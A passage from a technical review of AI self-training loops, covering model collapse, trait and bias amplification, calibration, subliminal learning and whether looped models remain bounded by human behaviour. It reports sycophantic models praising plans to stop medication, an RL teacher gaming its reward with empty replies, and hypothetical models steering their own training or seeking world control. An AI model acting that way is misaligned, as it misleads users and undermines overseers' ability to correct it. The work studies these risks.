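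Some of the decline may come from the extra training itself. After one round, the larger model's average was 64.5, down from 65.3. Training on a billion tokens of the original corpus instead gave 65.1, so the generated text accounts for perhaps 0.6 points of the loss. (The smaller model reportedly gained 6.4 points from the same corpus, which seems too much for a billion more tokens of text that it had already trained on.)

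Filtering the smaller model's text by how predictable it was to that model raised the average to 59.9 at best, its starting value. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement depends on people designing a pipeline that adds outside intelligence. Their experiments show that the simple loop fails, but they didn't run a successful pipeline to find out what made it work.

They also doubt that a loss of variety caused the decline, because the average similarity between generated texts had no consistent relation to the scores. That test is weak for the same reason that *V* is a poor guide to rare content. GPT-4o's judgments of the training text did show a decline in quality. For the smaller model without a prompt, it chose the original text in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three.

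Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, examined which kinds of sentence disappear. Five models, ranging from 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each went through eleven generations, counting the original model as the first. In every round, the current model generated 3,000 short texts and trained on them, with no human text mixed in.

In GPT-2, the smallest model, question marks fell by 92%, parentheses by 57%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%, while the use of words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. Some common measures of complexity also rose, and on their own they would have suggested that the writing was getting richer. The depth of sentence structures, as measured by an automatic parser, rose by 45%, and the variety of words within a passage grew by 10%.

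The larger models followed a different pattern:

| Type of feature | GPT-2 (124M) | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface markers, such as "however", "perhaps" and dashes | +25% | +252% | +200% | +345% |
| Local syntax, such as regular past tenses | −10% | +79% | +50% | +51% |
| Clause structure, such as questions and passives | −47% | +25% | +131% | −3% |
| Subjunctives | −53% | −71% | −44% | +4% |

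The rise in surface markers is the most consistent result. The claim in the paper's subtitle that "deep syntax dies" fits GPT-2 much better than Pythia-2.8B, where the deeper structures hardly changed. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became 44% more common, and a sharp increase in parentheses accounts for most of the rise in clause structure.

Liu argues that the number of nested grammatical relations a feature needs predicts its decline better than its rarity does. Across all five models, the rank correlation was 0.54 for grammatical depth and 0.23 for frequency. Training on human text instead produced no such pattern. But some of the depth ratings are debatable. Liu rates irregular past tenses as deeper than regular ones, although "went" needs no more grammar than "walked". (The overall correlation remains significant if the two have the same rating.)

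These results are compatible with the simple account of how rare outcomes disappear. Exclamation marks, which fell by 99% in GPT-2, started at about one per 1,000 tokens, or nearly 800 in each round's texts. Chance alone would change such a count by only about 4% per round, or somewhat more if exclamation marks cluster, so the large falls must come from a systematic bias in sampling or training. Sampling used a temperature of 0.9 and a penalty for repeating tokens, which could reduce punctuation and increase the variety of words. Liu reports that the pattern also appears with other sampling methods.

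### How little outside data is enough

Developers who train on mostly generated text need to know how much human text would keep the model in place. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple version of this problem. Let *P* be the distribution of outside data, *Q*<sub>*t*</sub> the model after *t* rounds, and α<sub>*t*</sub> the share of outside data in the next round:

*Q*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = α<sub>*t*</sub> *P* + (1 − α<sub>*t*</sub>) *Q*<sub>*t*</sub>

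As in the diffusion analysis, each round multiplies the remaining difference between the model and *P* by 1 − α<sub>*t*</sub>. If no outside share is exactly 1, the difference vanishes in the long run when the shares add up to infinity, even if they shrink towards zero. For example, the difference disappears with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of it remains with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Zenil and colleagues therefore reject the stronger claim that the outside share must stay above some fixed minimum.

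That calculation ignores sampling noise. With *N*<sub>*t*</sub> samples per round, they show that the error also vanishes if *N*<sub>*t*</sub>α<sub>*t*</sub>, the expected number of outside examples per round, grows without limit. In their example, the outside share α<sub>*t*</sub> is 1/(*t* + 2) and the sample size is (*t* + 2)². In the hundredth round (*t* = 99), about 1% of the data comes from outside, or about 100 examples out of 10,000. In later rounds, the number of outside examples keeps rising even as their share falls toward zero.

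The result assumes that *P* never changes, that the outside examples are fresh draws from it, and that each model reproduces its training mixture apart from sampling noise. It also assumes that outside information enters only as training examples. But as Zenil and colleagues state, a proof checker or the rules of Go can correct a model whose training data are entirely self-generated.

Their broader conclusion is that self-improvement requires "symbolic model synthesis". They define the term by function, as building explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models and testing them, so a neural network that does this qualifies. The mathematics shows that copying a distribution doesn't improve it, but this doesn't limit loops that include an independent test.

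### Loops with a filter can lose variety too

The entropy of a model's outputs usually falls when a loop works. In the running example, suppose the wrong answers are 75 different mistakes with a probability of 0.01 each, which gives the base model an entropy of 3.84 nats. An exact filter reduces this to 0.17 nats, but the two correct methods keep their original proportions relative to each other. If the model later drops the unusual method, entropy falls by only another 0.17 nats, so the harmless fall from removing mistakes is more than 20 times as large as the harmful fall from losing a correct method.

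Huang and colleagues separate the two with the formula

*H* = *h*(ρ) + ρ *H*<sup>+</sup> + (1 − ρ) *H*<sup>−</sup>

- *H* is the model's total entropy on a problem.
- ρ is the share of right answers.
- *h*(ρ) is the entropy of whether an answer is right or wrong, which never exceeds 0.69 nats.
- *H*<sup>+</sup> and *H*<sup>−</sup> are the entropies among right and wrong answers.

Wrong answers were several times as varied as right ones in their experiments, so higher accuracy alone lowers *H*. A fall in *H*<sup>+</sup> is a concern for developers, and the sampling noise described earlier can cause one on its own. The noise can even outweigh training that favours variety. Huang and colleagues penalised every sampled output equally, which should suppress common outputs most, but entropy still fell.

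One proposed penalty applies only to changes in the proportions among right answers. An ordinary KL penalty also resists the removal of wrong answers, so making it strong enough to protect a rare method can hold back accuracy. In tests with a small Qwen3 model, the new penalty preserved about as much variety among right answers as the KL penalty, with higher accuracy.

### Self-distillation and the choice of divergence

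On-Policy Self-Training and *CRISP* both use self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that sees extra information, often a correct solution the student wrote earlier. The teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas a verifier gives one verdict on the whole solution.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show why this can favour methods that are already common. They consider a fixed teacher, a correct solution *c* drawn at random, and a penalty of strength β for leaving the base model *p*<sub>0</sub>. The best student is then proportional to

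*p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) exp( (1/(1 + β)) E<sub>*c*</sub>[log (*p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *c*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*))] )

The exponent measures how much more likely output *y* becomes when the teacher sees a correct solution. In the running example, 96% of correct solutions use the standard method. Suppose seeing a standard solution raises the teacher's probability for that method from 0.24 to 0.80 and leaves the unusual method at 0.01, while seeing an unusual solution raises the probability of each method to 0.40. Without a penalty, the standard method goes from 24 times as common as the unusual one to about 67 times, whereas a verifier would have left the ratio at 24 because both methods are correct.

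The table compares self-distillation with GRPO, averaged over four sets of science questions:

| Model and training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better than GRPO with one attempt per question and worse with 16. The questions are multiple-choice, though, and random guessing among four options would produce at least one correct answer in 16 attempts about 99% of the time. Some of GRPO's lead at 16 attempts may therefore come from less consistent guessing.

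A second task, which avoids this problem, required models to find paths through a graph with several valid routes, some shorter than others. Self-distilled models did well on similar graphs but failed completely on a test that removed links from some routes and so required more than one strategy. Showing the teacher a varied set of correct solutions from other models didn't prevent this failure.

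The loss function also affects variety. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, compare forward KL, which averages over the teacher's next-token probabilities, with reverse KL, which averages over the student's. Both have the same solution if the student can match the teacher exactly, but the choice between them matters when it can't.

Suppose a student can't tell two problems apart. On the first, the teacher uses method A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%. On the second, it swaps the figures for B and C. The best compromise depends on the divergence:

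| | Method A | Method B | Method C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, average over the two problems | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.70 |
| Student, forward KL | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.04 |
| Student, reverse KL | 92% | 4% | 4% | 0.34 |

The teacher has lower entropy than the first student because it has information that identifies its problem. Forward KL makes the student cover every method the teacher uses, while reverse KL favours the method that is safe on both problems. Zucchet and Linderman prove that a student trained to an optimum with forward KL has, on average, entropy equal to the teacher's plus the remaining divergence. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy but can raise it when the teacher is very hard to match.

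In self-distillation, a fall in the student's entropy also lowers the next teacher's. When Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed with reverse KL but stayed stable with a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL. Entropy also collapsed when the teacher was always the latest student, but not when the teacher's weights were a slow running average of the student's. They ran each setting only once.

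Stable entropy doesn't guarantee varied solutions. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that their self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models on the science questions, yet gained less from extra attempts. A model can vary its wording and still use the same method in every attempt. Developers should therefore count distinct methods, or at least compare pass@1 with pass@*k*.

### What human data protect

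Human data keep the rate of human behaviour above a minimum, as the earlier mixing bounds showed. Suppose half of every training set is human text with the same feature rates as the original model, and self-training otherwise changes each feature by the same factor per round as in Liu's GPT-2 run. Question marks would settle about 18% below the human rate instead of falling by 92% in ten rounds. Words such as "however" would level off about 9% above the human rate instead of more than doubling.

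The floor applies only to behaviour in the human data. A set of 1,000 demonstrations has a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that people show one time in 1,000, and reusing the set leaves the same gap in every round. A set of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Liu suggests giving extra weight to human text with complex clauses, since self-training doesn't restore them, but the experiments didn't test this weighting.

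A model trained partly on human data can still learn new behaviour. In the GPT-2 calculation, the increase levels off because self-training raises the frequency of "however" by only about 8.5% per round, which the human half of the data can offset. A filter can favour a rare output much more strongly, and then the output stays rare only if human data make up a large share of the training data. If half the training data use a method that no person has tried, a model that reproduces the data will use it half the time.

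## What changes that the filter does not check: bias, confidence and character traits

A filter that checks only whether answers are right can also change how sure a model sounds, how long its answers are and which subjects it favours. Every output has many properties, and training on the accepted outputs copies all of them. After one exact round, the share of outputs with a given trait is

new share = old share × (acceptance rate of outputs with the trait) / (overall acceptance rate)

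The trait therefore becomes more common whenever outputs that have it pass more often than average, whatever the reason.

Suppose a model gives 40% of its answers in a confident tone and hedges the rest. Confident answers are right 31% of the time and hedged ones 21%, so the overall acceptance rate is 25%. The model also uses British spelling in half its answers, which has nothing to do with whether they are right. One exact round raises the confident share to 0.40 × 0.31 / 0.25, or about 50%. Repeating the filter on the same problems would change nothing more. But if the developers bring in new problems each round, and the two acceptance rates stay at 31% and 21%, the confident share keeps rising:

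| Rounds | Confident tone | British spelling, on average | British spelling, typical deviation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 82% | 50% | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 5 points |

The last column assumes 1,000 accepted outputs per round. Selection pushes the tone toward confidence, while the spelling drifts randomly because nothing corrects it. The base model's confident answers were more likely to be right, but after ten rounds nearly every answer sounds confident, so a confident tone is no longer useful evidence that an answer is right.

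OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models from GPT-5.1 onwards increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to answers with creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026) reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which makes goblins about 78 times as common per response with this personality as elsewhere. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. The formula above does not cover that spread, which happened because training on some outputs changed others. OpenAI notes that the habit developed without the drop in test scores that usually exposes a fault.

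### Image classes that become unequal

Ferbach and colleagues tested the effect of selection on an image generator. They first trained it on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten equally common classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and selection kept 2,500 for retraining. The reward was a separate classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it assigned to any class.

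This reward was not tied to any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Over successive rounds, the average reward rose and the class proportions became more unequal. In another run, where the reward was the probability of "airplane", the generator collapsed to producing airplanes over ten rounds.

Adding two real images for every selected one kept the classes roughly equal, and the reward still rose before levelling off. The earlier mixing bounds explain only part of this result. If training reproduces its data exactly, the bounds imply that every class stays above 6.7%, two-thirds of its original share, but a single class could still reach 40%.

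### Iterated learning and small initial biases

Cognitive scientists study a similar process in people, called iterated learning. Each person learns a rule or a language from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory of iterated learning to language models.

In Ren and colleagues' analysis, every learner starts with the same prior *P*<sub>0</sub>(*h*), which assigns a probability to each hypothesis *h* about the pattern behind the examples. After seeing examples *d*, the learner picks the hypothesis that maximises *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*<sub>0</sub>(*h*) and uses it to generate new examples for the next learner. They prove that, after enough generations, the chain of learners settles on a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that the filter allows, so a slight initial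 preference can become the only behaviour.

This result depends on each learner picking the most probable hypothesis. Learners could instead pick at random, in proportion to each hypothesis's probability given the examples. In that case, if one generation's hypotheses follow the prior, the next generation's do too, so an initial preference of 55% stays at 55% on average. Low sampling temperatures bring a model closer to always picking the most probable option, and they made the chains converge faster in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

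Most of those experiments passed examples from one prompt to the next without changing any weights. In one task, models including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku had to work out which objects turned on a light. One object was a screen, and an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen afterwards biased the models towards rules that labelled it "off". The eight starting examples fitted both a rule with that label and a rule without it.

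Some chains included a program that checked each proposed rule against the starting examples. The final rules explained an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight examples without this check, depending on the model, and 6.5 to 7.7 with it. But the share of chains that ended with the "off" label rose for three of the four models and stayed at 90% for the other. The check didn't reduce this bias because both rules could pass it.

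A second task started with 20 acronyms, between two and ten of which were common words. When each generation simply imitated the last, the final share of common words was 44% in the chain that started with two, and over 90% in the others. Passing on only uncommon acronyms held the final share to between 22% and 50%, which was still above the starting share in three of the five cases.

Ren and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on pairs of its own answers, which another model had ranked by helpfulness. The answers became more helpful and much longer. Instructing the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth in length while keeping helpfulness high, but too strong a preference for brevity reduced helpfulness. A developer who knows about a bias can therefore make the filter select against it, but the answers may lose some of the quality the filter was meant to select for.

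### Which planted traits grow

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether repeated training strengthens a trait a model already has. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They gave a model one of seven traits by training it on a small set of examples. This seed model produced training data for the next model, and so on.

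After each cycle, GPT-4o-mini scored the new model's answers to 12 questions for the trait on a scale of 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

The experiments used three kinds of training. Two trained a model to imitate the previous model's unfiltered output, one using answers to questions and the other using free-form documents. Both normally restarted from the initial model in every cycle. The third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), continued from the latest model and trained it to prefer its own answers to the initial model's.

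| Trait | Imitating answers | Imitating documents | Continued DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss (mystical, effusive tone) | Mostly flat or fading | Grew in 5 runs | Grew strongly |
| Lucky (superstitious optimism) | Mostly flat or fading | – | Grew, sometimes to an extreme |
| Hopelessness | Grew in some settings | – | – |
| Sycophancy | Grew in some settings | – | – |
| Misalignment (such as reckless financial advice) | Flat or fading | Grew in 2 runs | Rose very slightly |
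| Pessimism about NVIDIA shares (scored as general caution) | Mostly flat or fading | Grew in 5 runs | – |
| Misanthropy | – | – | Grew moderately |

*A dash means no reported result.*

Growth was rare and fragile under imitation, appearing in only 12 of 270 document runs. When Roe and colleagues repeated cases of growth from imitating answers, it recurred in 25% of reruns that kept the same seed model, but in only one of 170 reruns that retrained the seed model. In one case, the "lucky" trait grew with 24 seed examples but fell to nearly zero with 26.

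The selection formula may explain why the trait grew under DPO. Imitation without a filter accepts every output, so the trait gains no advantage. In the DPO runs, the preferred answers came from the model with more of the trait, so every cycle rewarded it. Restarting from the initial model each cycle mostly stopped the growth. But continued training was not enough to cause growth by itself, since imitating documents without restarting produced no significant amplification.

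Ren and colleagues' theory that biases inevitably grow is about preferences already in the starting model, whereas Roe and colleagues planted new ones, so these results do not necessarily contradict it. A restarted model trained on few examples probably reverts to its original behavior, and the planted trait fades. With 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, the data had more influence and the bliss score stayed roughly constant.

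Roe and colleagues describe the loss of coherence as a natural shield against amplification. Their luckiest model, for example, answered almost entirely in emojis. This protection seems weakest for sycophancy. Some models stayed fluent as they grew more sycophantic, and praised plans to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils. Users may also reward sycophancy, so developers can't count on incoherence to reveal it.

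### Loss of calibration

When a well-calibrated model reports 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue that loops such as STaR damage calibration because they train only on correct solutions, so the model never sees its own mistakes labelled as mistakes.

The EpiCaR paper measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". To calculate calibration error, it grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0 is perfect. The table shows results on the MATH competition problems after three rounds of training, where EpiCaR is the paper's alternative method.

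| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, STaR | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, STaR | Calibration error, EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
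| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

Calibration error on MATH clearly worsened in only one of the six models, although Yeom and colleagues claim that STaR "consistently incurs a calibration cost". On the easier GSM8K problems, that model's error fell from 0.364 to 0.099. A general rise in confidence would explain both changes. It would make the model overconfident on MATH, where it was right 43% of the time, and correct its underconfidence on GSM8K, where it was right 86% of the time. Developers should measure calibration on both easy and hard problems, because an average over the two could hide a large change.

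EpiCaR keeps the wrong attempts and trains the model to answer "no" when asked whether they are correct. On MATH, four of the six models had lower calibration error than with STaR, and in all six, confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two models whose calibration error did not improve were the smallest, so the extra training did not reliably fix calibration where the base model was weak.

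### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data with no mention of it, which they call subliminal learning. Deleting every output that displays a trait can therefore fail to stop it from spreading.

In the experiment, also described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model receives a prompt such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes shows the same obsession. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models.

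A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher is a slightly fine-tuned copy of the student, with weights that differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. For any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix describing how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this movement with Δ is η‖*J*Δ‖², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher, even on unrelated inputs, usually moves the student's weights partly in the direction of Δ and can't move them against it.

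Self-training meets this condition because every model in the loop descends from the same base model. A verifier that checks mathematical answers might therefore pass solutions that carry an unrelated trait into the next round, even if the developers restart training from the original weights.

It is uncertain how often this happens. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. If that is right, loops that update all the weights may be less prone to it. Roe and colleagues also used LoRA, and many of their planted traits faded even though the training data openly displayed them, so a shared starting point makes transmission possible but does not guarantee it.

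### Whether values drift

The research agenda *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, written up by Quintin Pope and including work by two collaborators, considers models that choose or create their own training data over many rounds. Pope distinguishes satisfying people's preferences in one interaction from continuing to do so after repeated learning. Current training mostly rewards the first, so a series of updates that each seem reasonable could add up to a change nobody wanted.

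One of Pope's examples is a model with a small bias against a demographic group. If its developers ask it to remove "factually implausible" texts, it may keep hostile texts about that group and delete favourable ones. The next model learns from the filtered texts and judges the group even more harshly. Pope also suggests that future models may understand how their outputs affect training and use this to steer their own preferences.

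The experiments support this concern where selection is biased. Ferbach and colleagues' classifier made the image classes unequal without any instruction to do so, and continued DPO pushed some traits to extremes. There is much less evidence that values shift without such selection. Most planted traits stayed flat or faded under imitation, and misalignment hardly rose even under continued DPO.

None of these experiments gave a capable model control over its training data for many rounds, or tested whether it would try to protect or change its own goals. They measured what models wrote in response to short questions, and a model could give the same advice about hobbies and neighbours while acting differently on a long task.

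### Tracking traits from round to round

Developers can track traits with a fixed set of questions that they ask after every round:

1. Before training, choose traits that the filter or human graders might reward by accident, such as flattery, excessive hedging and length. Include honesty and any other trait that must not change.
2. Write questions that leave room for each trait without asking for it. "When is the best time to start a new project?" can draw out mysticism, hopelessness or ordinary advice. Keep these questions out of the training data.
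3. After each round, sample several answers to every question from the new model and the base model. Have the same judge score both sets without knowing which model wrote them.
4. Record coherence, length and calibration alongside the trait scores.
5. Compare the results with the base model's and set a limit on the total change for each trait.

The comparison in step 5 matters because a trait that rises by 3 points per round may look like noise each time, yet be 30 points above its original level after ten. The judge must also stay the same, because further training can change its standards.

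Twelve questions per trait are enough to detect large changes but not small ones. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, the standard error is about 6 points with 12 questions and 1.4 points with 200. Twelve questions can therefore reliably detect changes of roughly 12 points or more, while 200 can detect changes of about 3. A developer who tracks 20 traits should also expect about one false alarm per round at the usual 5% threshold, so a surprising result needs to be retested with new questions.

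A fixed list can't include traits that nobody thought of, such as a fondness for goblins. Pope proposes mixing texts from the old and new models, grouping them automatically by content, and asking another model to label the groups. If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" come from the new model, training may have made that model fonder of geese. The grouping can pick up trivial differences in phrasing or put opposite opinions together, so someone still has to read the texts. Once they find a real change, they can add questions about it to the list and put those questions to the base model and every saved model from earlier rounds, which should show when the change began.

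## Judging whether a model is still bounded by human behaviour

A developer who calls a looped model "still basically human" is usually making a safety claim. The developer reasons that people almost never do certain things, so a model that closely imitates people will seldom do them, and a model that has moved only a little from that imitator will do them only a little more often.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the first two steps for the most extreme case. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had that control. A model that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and imitation training pushes a model towards being indistinguishable from one.

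The last step relies on the density-ratio limit described earlier. If no output's ratio exceeds *M*, then for any kind of output *B*

*P*<sub>loop</sub>(*B*) ≤ *M* × *P*<sub>base</sub>(*B*)

Even a small *M* can allow real harm. If *M* is 4 and the base model recommends a lethal dose once in a million answers, a looped model that gives ten million answers a day could recommend one 40 times a day. A limit of 4 on each reply also becomes a limit of 4¹⁰, or about a million, on a task that takes ten replies.

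The premise about people is best supported for things they could easily do but don't. Nobody has had the opportunity to rule everyone else, so there is little evidence of what people would do with it. A training loop that makes a model much more capable than people increases the chance that the model will face such situations.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator could become dangerous. One, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that accurate prediction requires choices about what to compute, so a part of the model might pursue accuracy as a goal and seek control of the world to achieve it. They reply that this part would only have evidence of its choices affecting the computation that produces a prediction, so the simplest account of its surroundings would leave out the rest of the world. This reply concerns models trained only to predict people. It does not apply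 unchanged to a loop that also selects outputs for their results and trains the next model on them.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The argument uses the base model as a stand-in for people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail. Imitation training makes KL(person ‖ base model) small, and a penalty in later training keeps KL(new model ‖ base model) small, but neither limits KL(new model ‖ person). Suppose a person never takes some action, the base model and the new model both take it once in a thousand times, and all three otherwise behave identically. Then KL(person ‖ base model) is about 0.001 nats and KL(new model ‖ base model) is zero, but KL(new model ‖ person) is infinite.

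An imitator is uncertain about how people behave, so it gives some probability to things they never do. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable account of a person's behaviour and gives more weight to those that shorter programs can express. One account might be that the person will go on behaving as before. Another might be that the person will do so until some event that has never yet happened, and will then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the record equally well, so the imitator gives the second less weight only because it takes a longer program to express.

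If that extra length were 10 bits, the second account would have about a thousandth of the weight of the first. A model that switched entirely to the rewarded behaviour after the event would then diverge from the imitator by at most 6.9 nats. (A real program would need more bits than this.)

The theorem shows that when something happens for the first time, a model can earn almost the maximum reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. That limit depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward, the event and one number in the calculation, not on how safe the person being imitated was or how long the model keeps acting. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the limit therefore grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result is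 worrying when the reward is flawed, because the behaviour that earns the most may then be bad.

One experiment tested part of this with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy, trained by RL, played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unchanged copy played the student. The teacher's reward was a separate model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher could diverge from the original Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

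With a budget of 20 nats of divergence from the original model, the teacher learned to give empty replies, and the student did the same. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because once a conversation has gone silent, the original model is also likely to stay silent. With 10 nats, the teacher gave empty replies only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations, even though the same budget allowed less divergence per token.

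The experiment supports the mechanism more than the theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. Cohen and colleagues did not measure the distance from human conversation. They argue that 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations.

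An assessor should look at the total divergence over a whole task. They should also measure the base model's rate of bad outputs in unfamiliar situations, because the limit *M* multiplies that rate even if the true human rate is zero. A limit on total variation gives less protection than one on KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even when the base model copies a trusted person perfectly.

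### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2022. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person instead of acting.

| Action | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 | Cautious imitator |
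|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

If the true account is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any model that stays within a KL limit measured from the imitator then also stays within the same limit measured from the person, which fixes the broken step. Developers can choose how likely the true account is to stay in the set, but a higher probability requires a larger set and therefore more requests for help.

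The imitator's requests become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but there can still be many of them. If the probability of a request at step *t* were 1/√*t*, that sum would be finite and the imitator would still make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps. A person also has to be available to answer each one.

Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that comparing several trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend this where a failure could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. They also accept that keeping a model close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people. If a model is trained repeatedly on its own output, the guarantee would have to hold in every round. To keep the total chance of failure over eight rounds below 1%, for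 example, developers could allow each round an eighth of 1%.

### Whether each round can preserve alignment

Iterated amplification takes a different approach. It accepts that the model will move far beyond any one person and tries to preserve its alignment, meaning that it keeps trying to do what people want. In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested, a round works as follows:

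1. A person receives a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that answer directly.

The person and the copies together form the amplified overseer, which should be somewhat more capable than the model alone. To save human effort, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. The person's choices define what counts as a good answer in this loop, whereas expert iteration has an outside measure of success, such as winning a game.

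If each person has two assistants, the model after ten exact rounds answers as a team of 1,023 people would. "Bounded by human behaviour" then means bounded by what such a team would do, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model resembles one person.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program instead of a person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training used tens of millions of solved examples. The experiments show that the loop can be stable without an answer key. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show that people can split up real problems this way, and did not test alignment.

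In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) objects that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. If each person sees only a fragment of the work, nobody may understand what the whole system is doing. He also asks how quickly alignment degrades when models imitate people inexactly, especially when later models imitate systems built from earlier imitations. Even if people cannot tell a model apart from a person, the model could still have any fault that people cannot detect.

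In replies printed with the post, Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and says his plan does not rely on it. The overseer is supposed to be smarter than the next model and to have some insight into how that model makes decisions, so that it can catch harmful side effects before they spread. He says he would largely give up on the approach if this kind of oversight proved impossible.

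A small calculation shows how much depends on the overseer. Suppose each answer relies on two answers from the previous model, each person introduces a new fault 0.1% of the time, and the overseer catches some share of the faults in the answers it receives.

| Inherited faults caught | Faulty answers after ten rounds | With further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | Approaches 100% |
| 40% | About 2.6% | Keeps growing |
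| 90% | About 0.13% | Stays there |

The overseer has to catch more than half of the faults it inherits. With ten assistants per person, it would have to catch more than nine in ten. These figures assume that the share caught stays constant, which may be too optimistic. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers AI systems that do alignment research, warns that training tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Shared weights and data also make AI systems' mistakes more alike, so adding copies of a model as reviewers may help very little.

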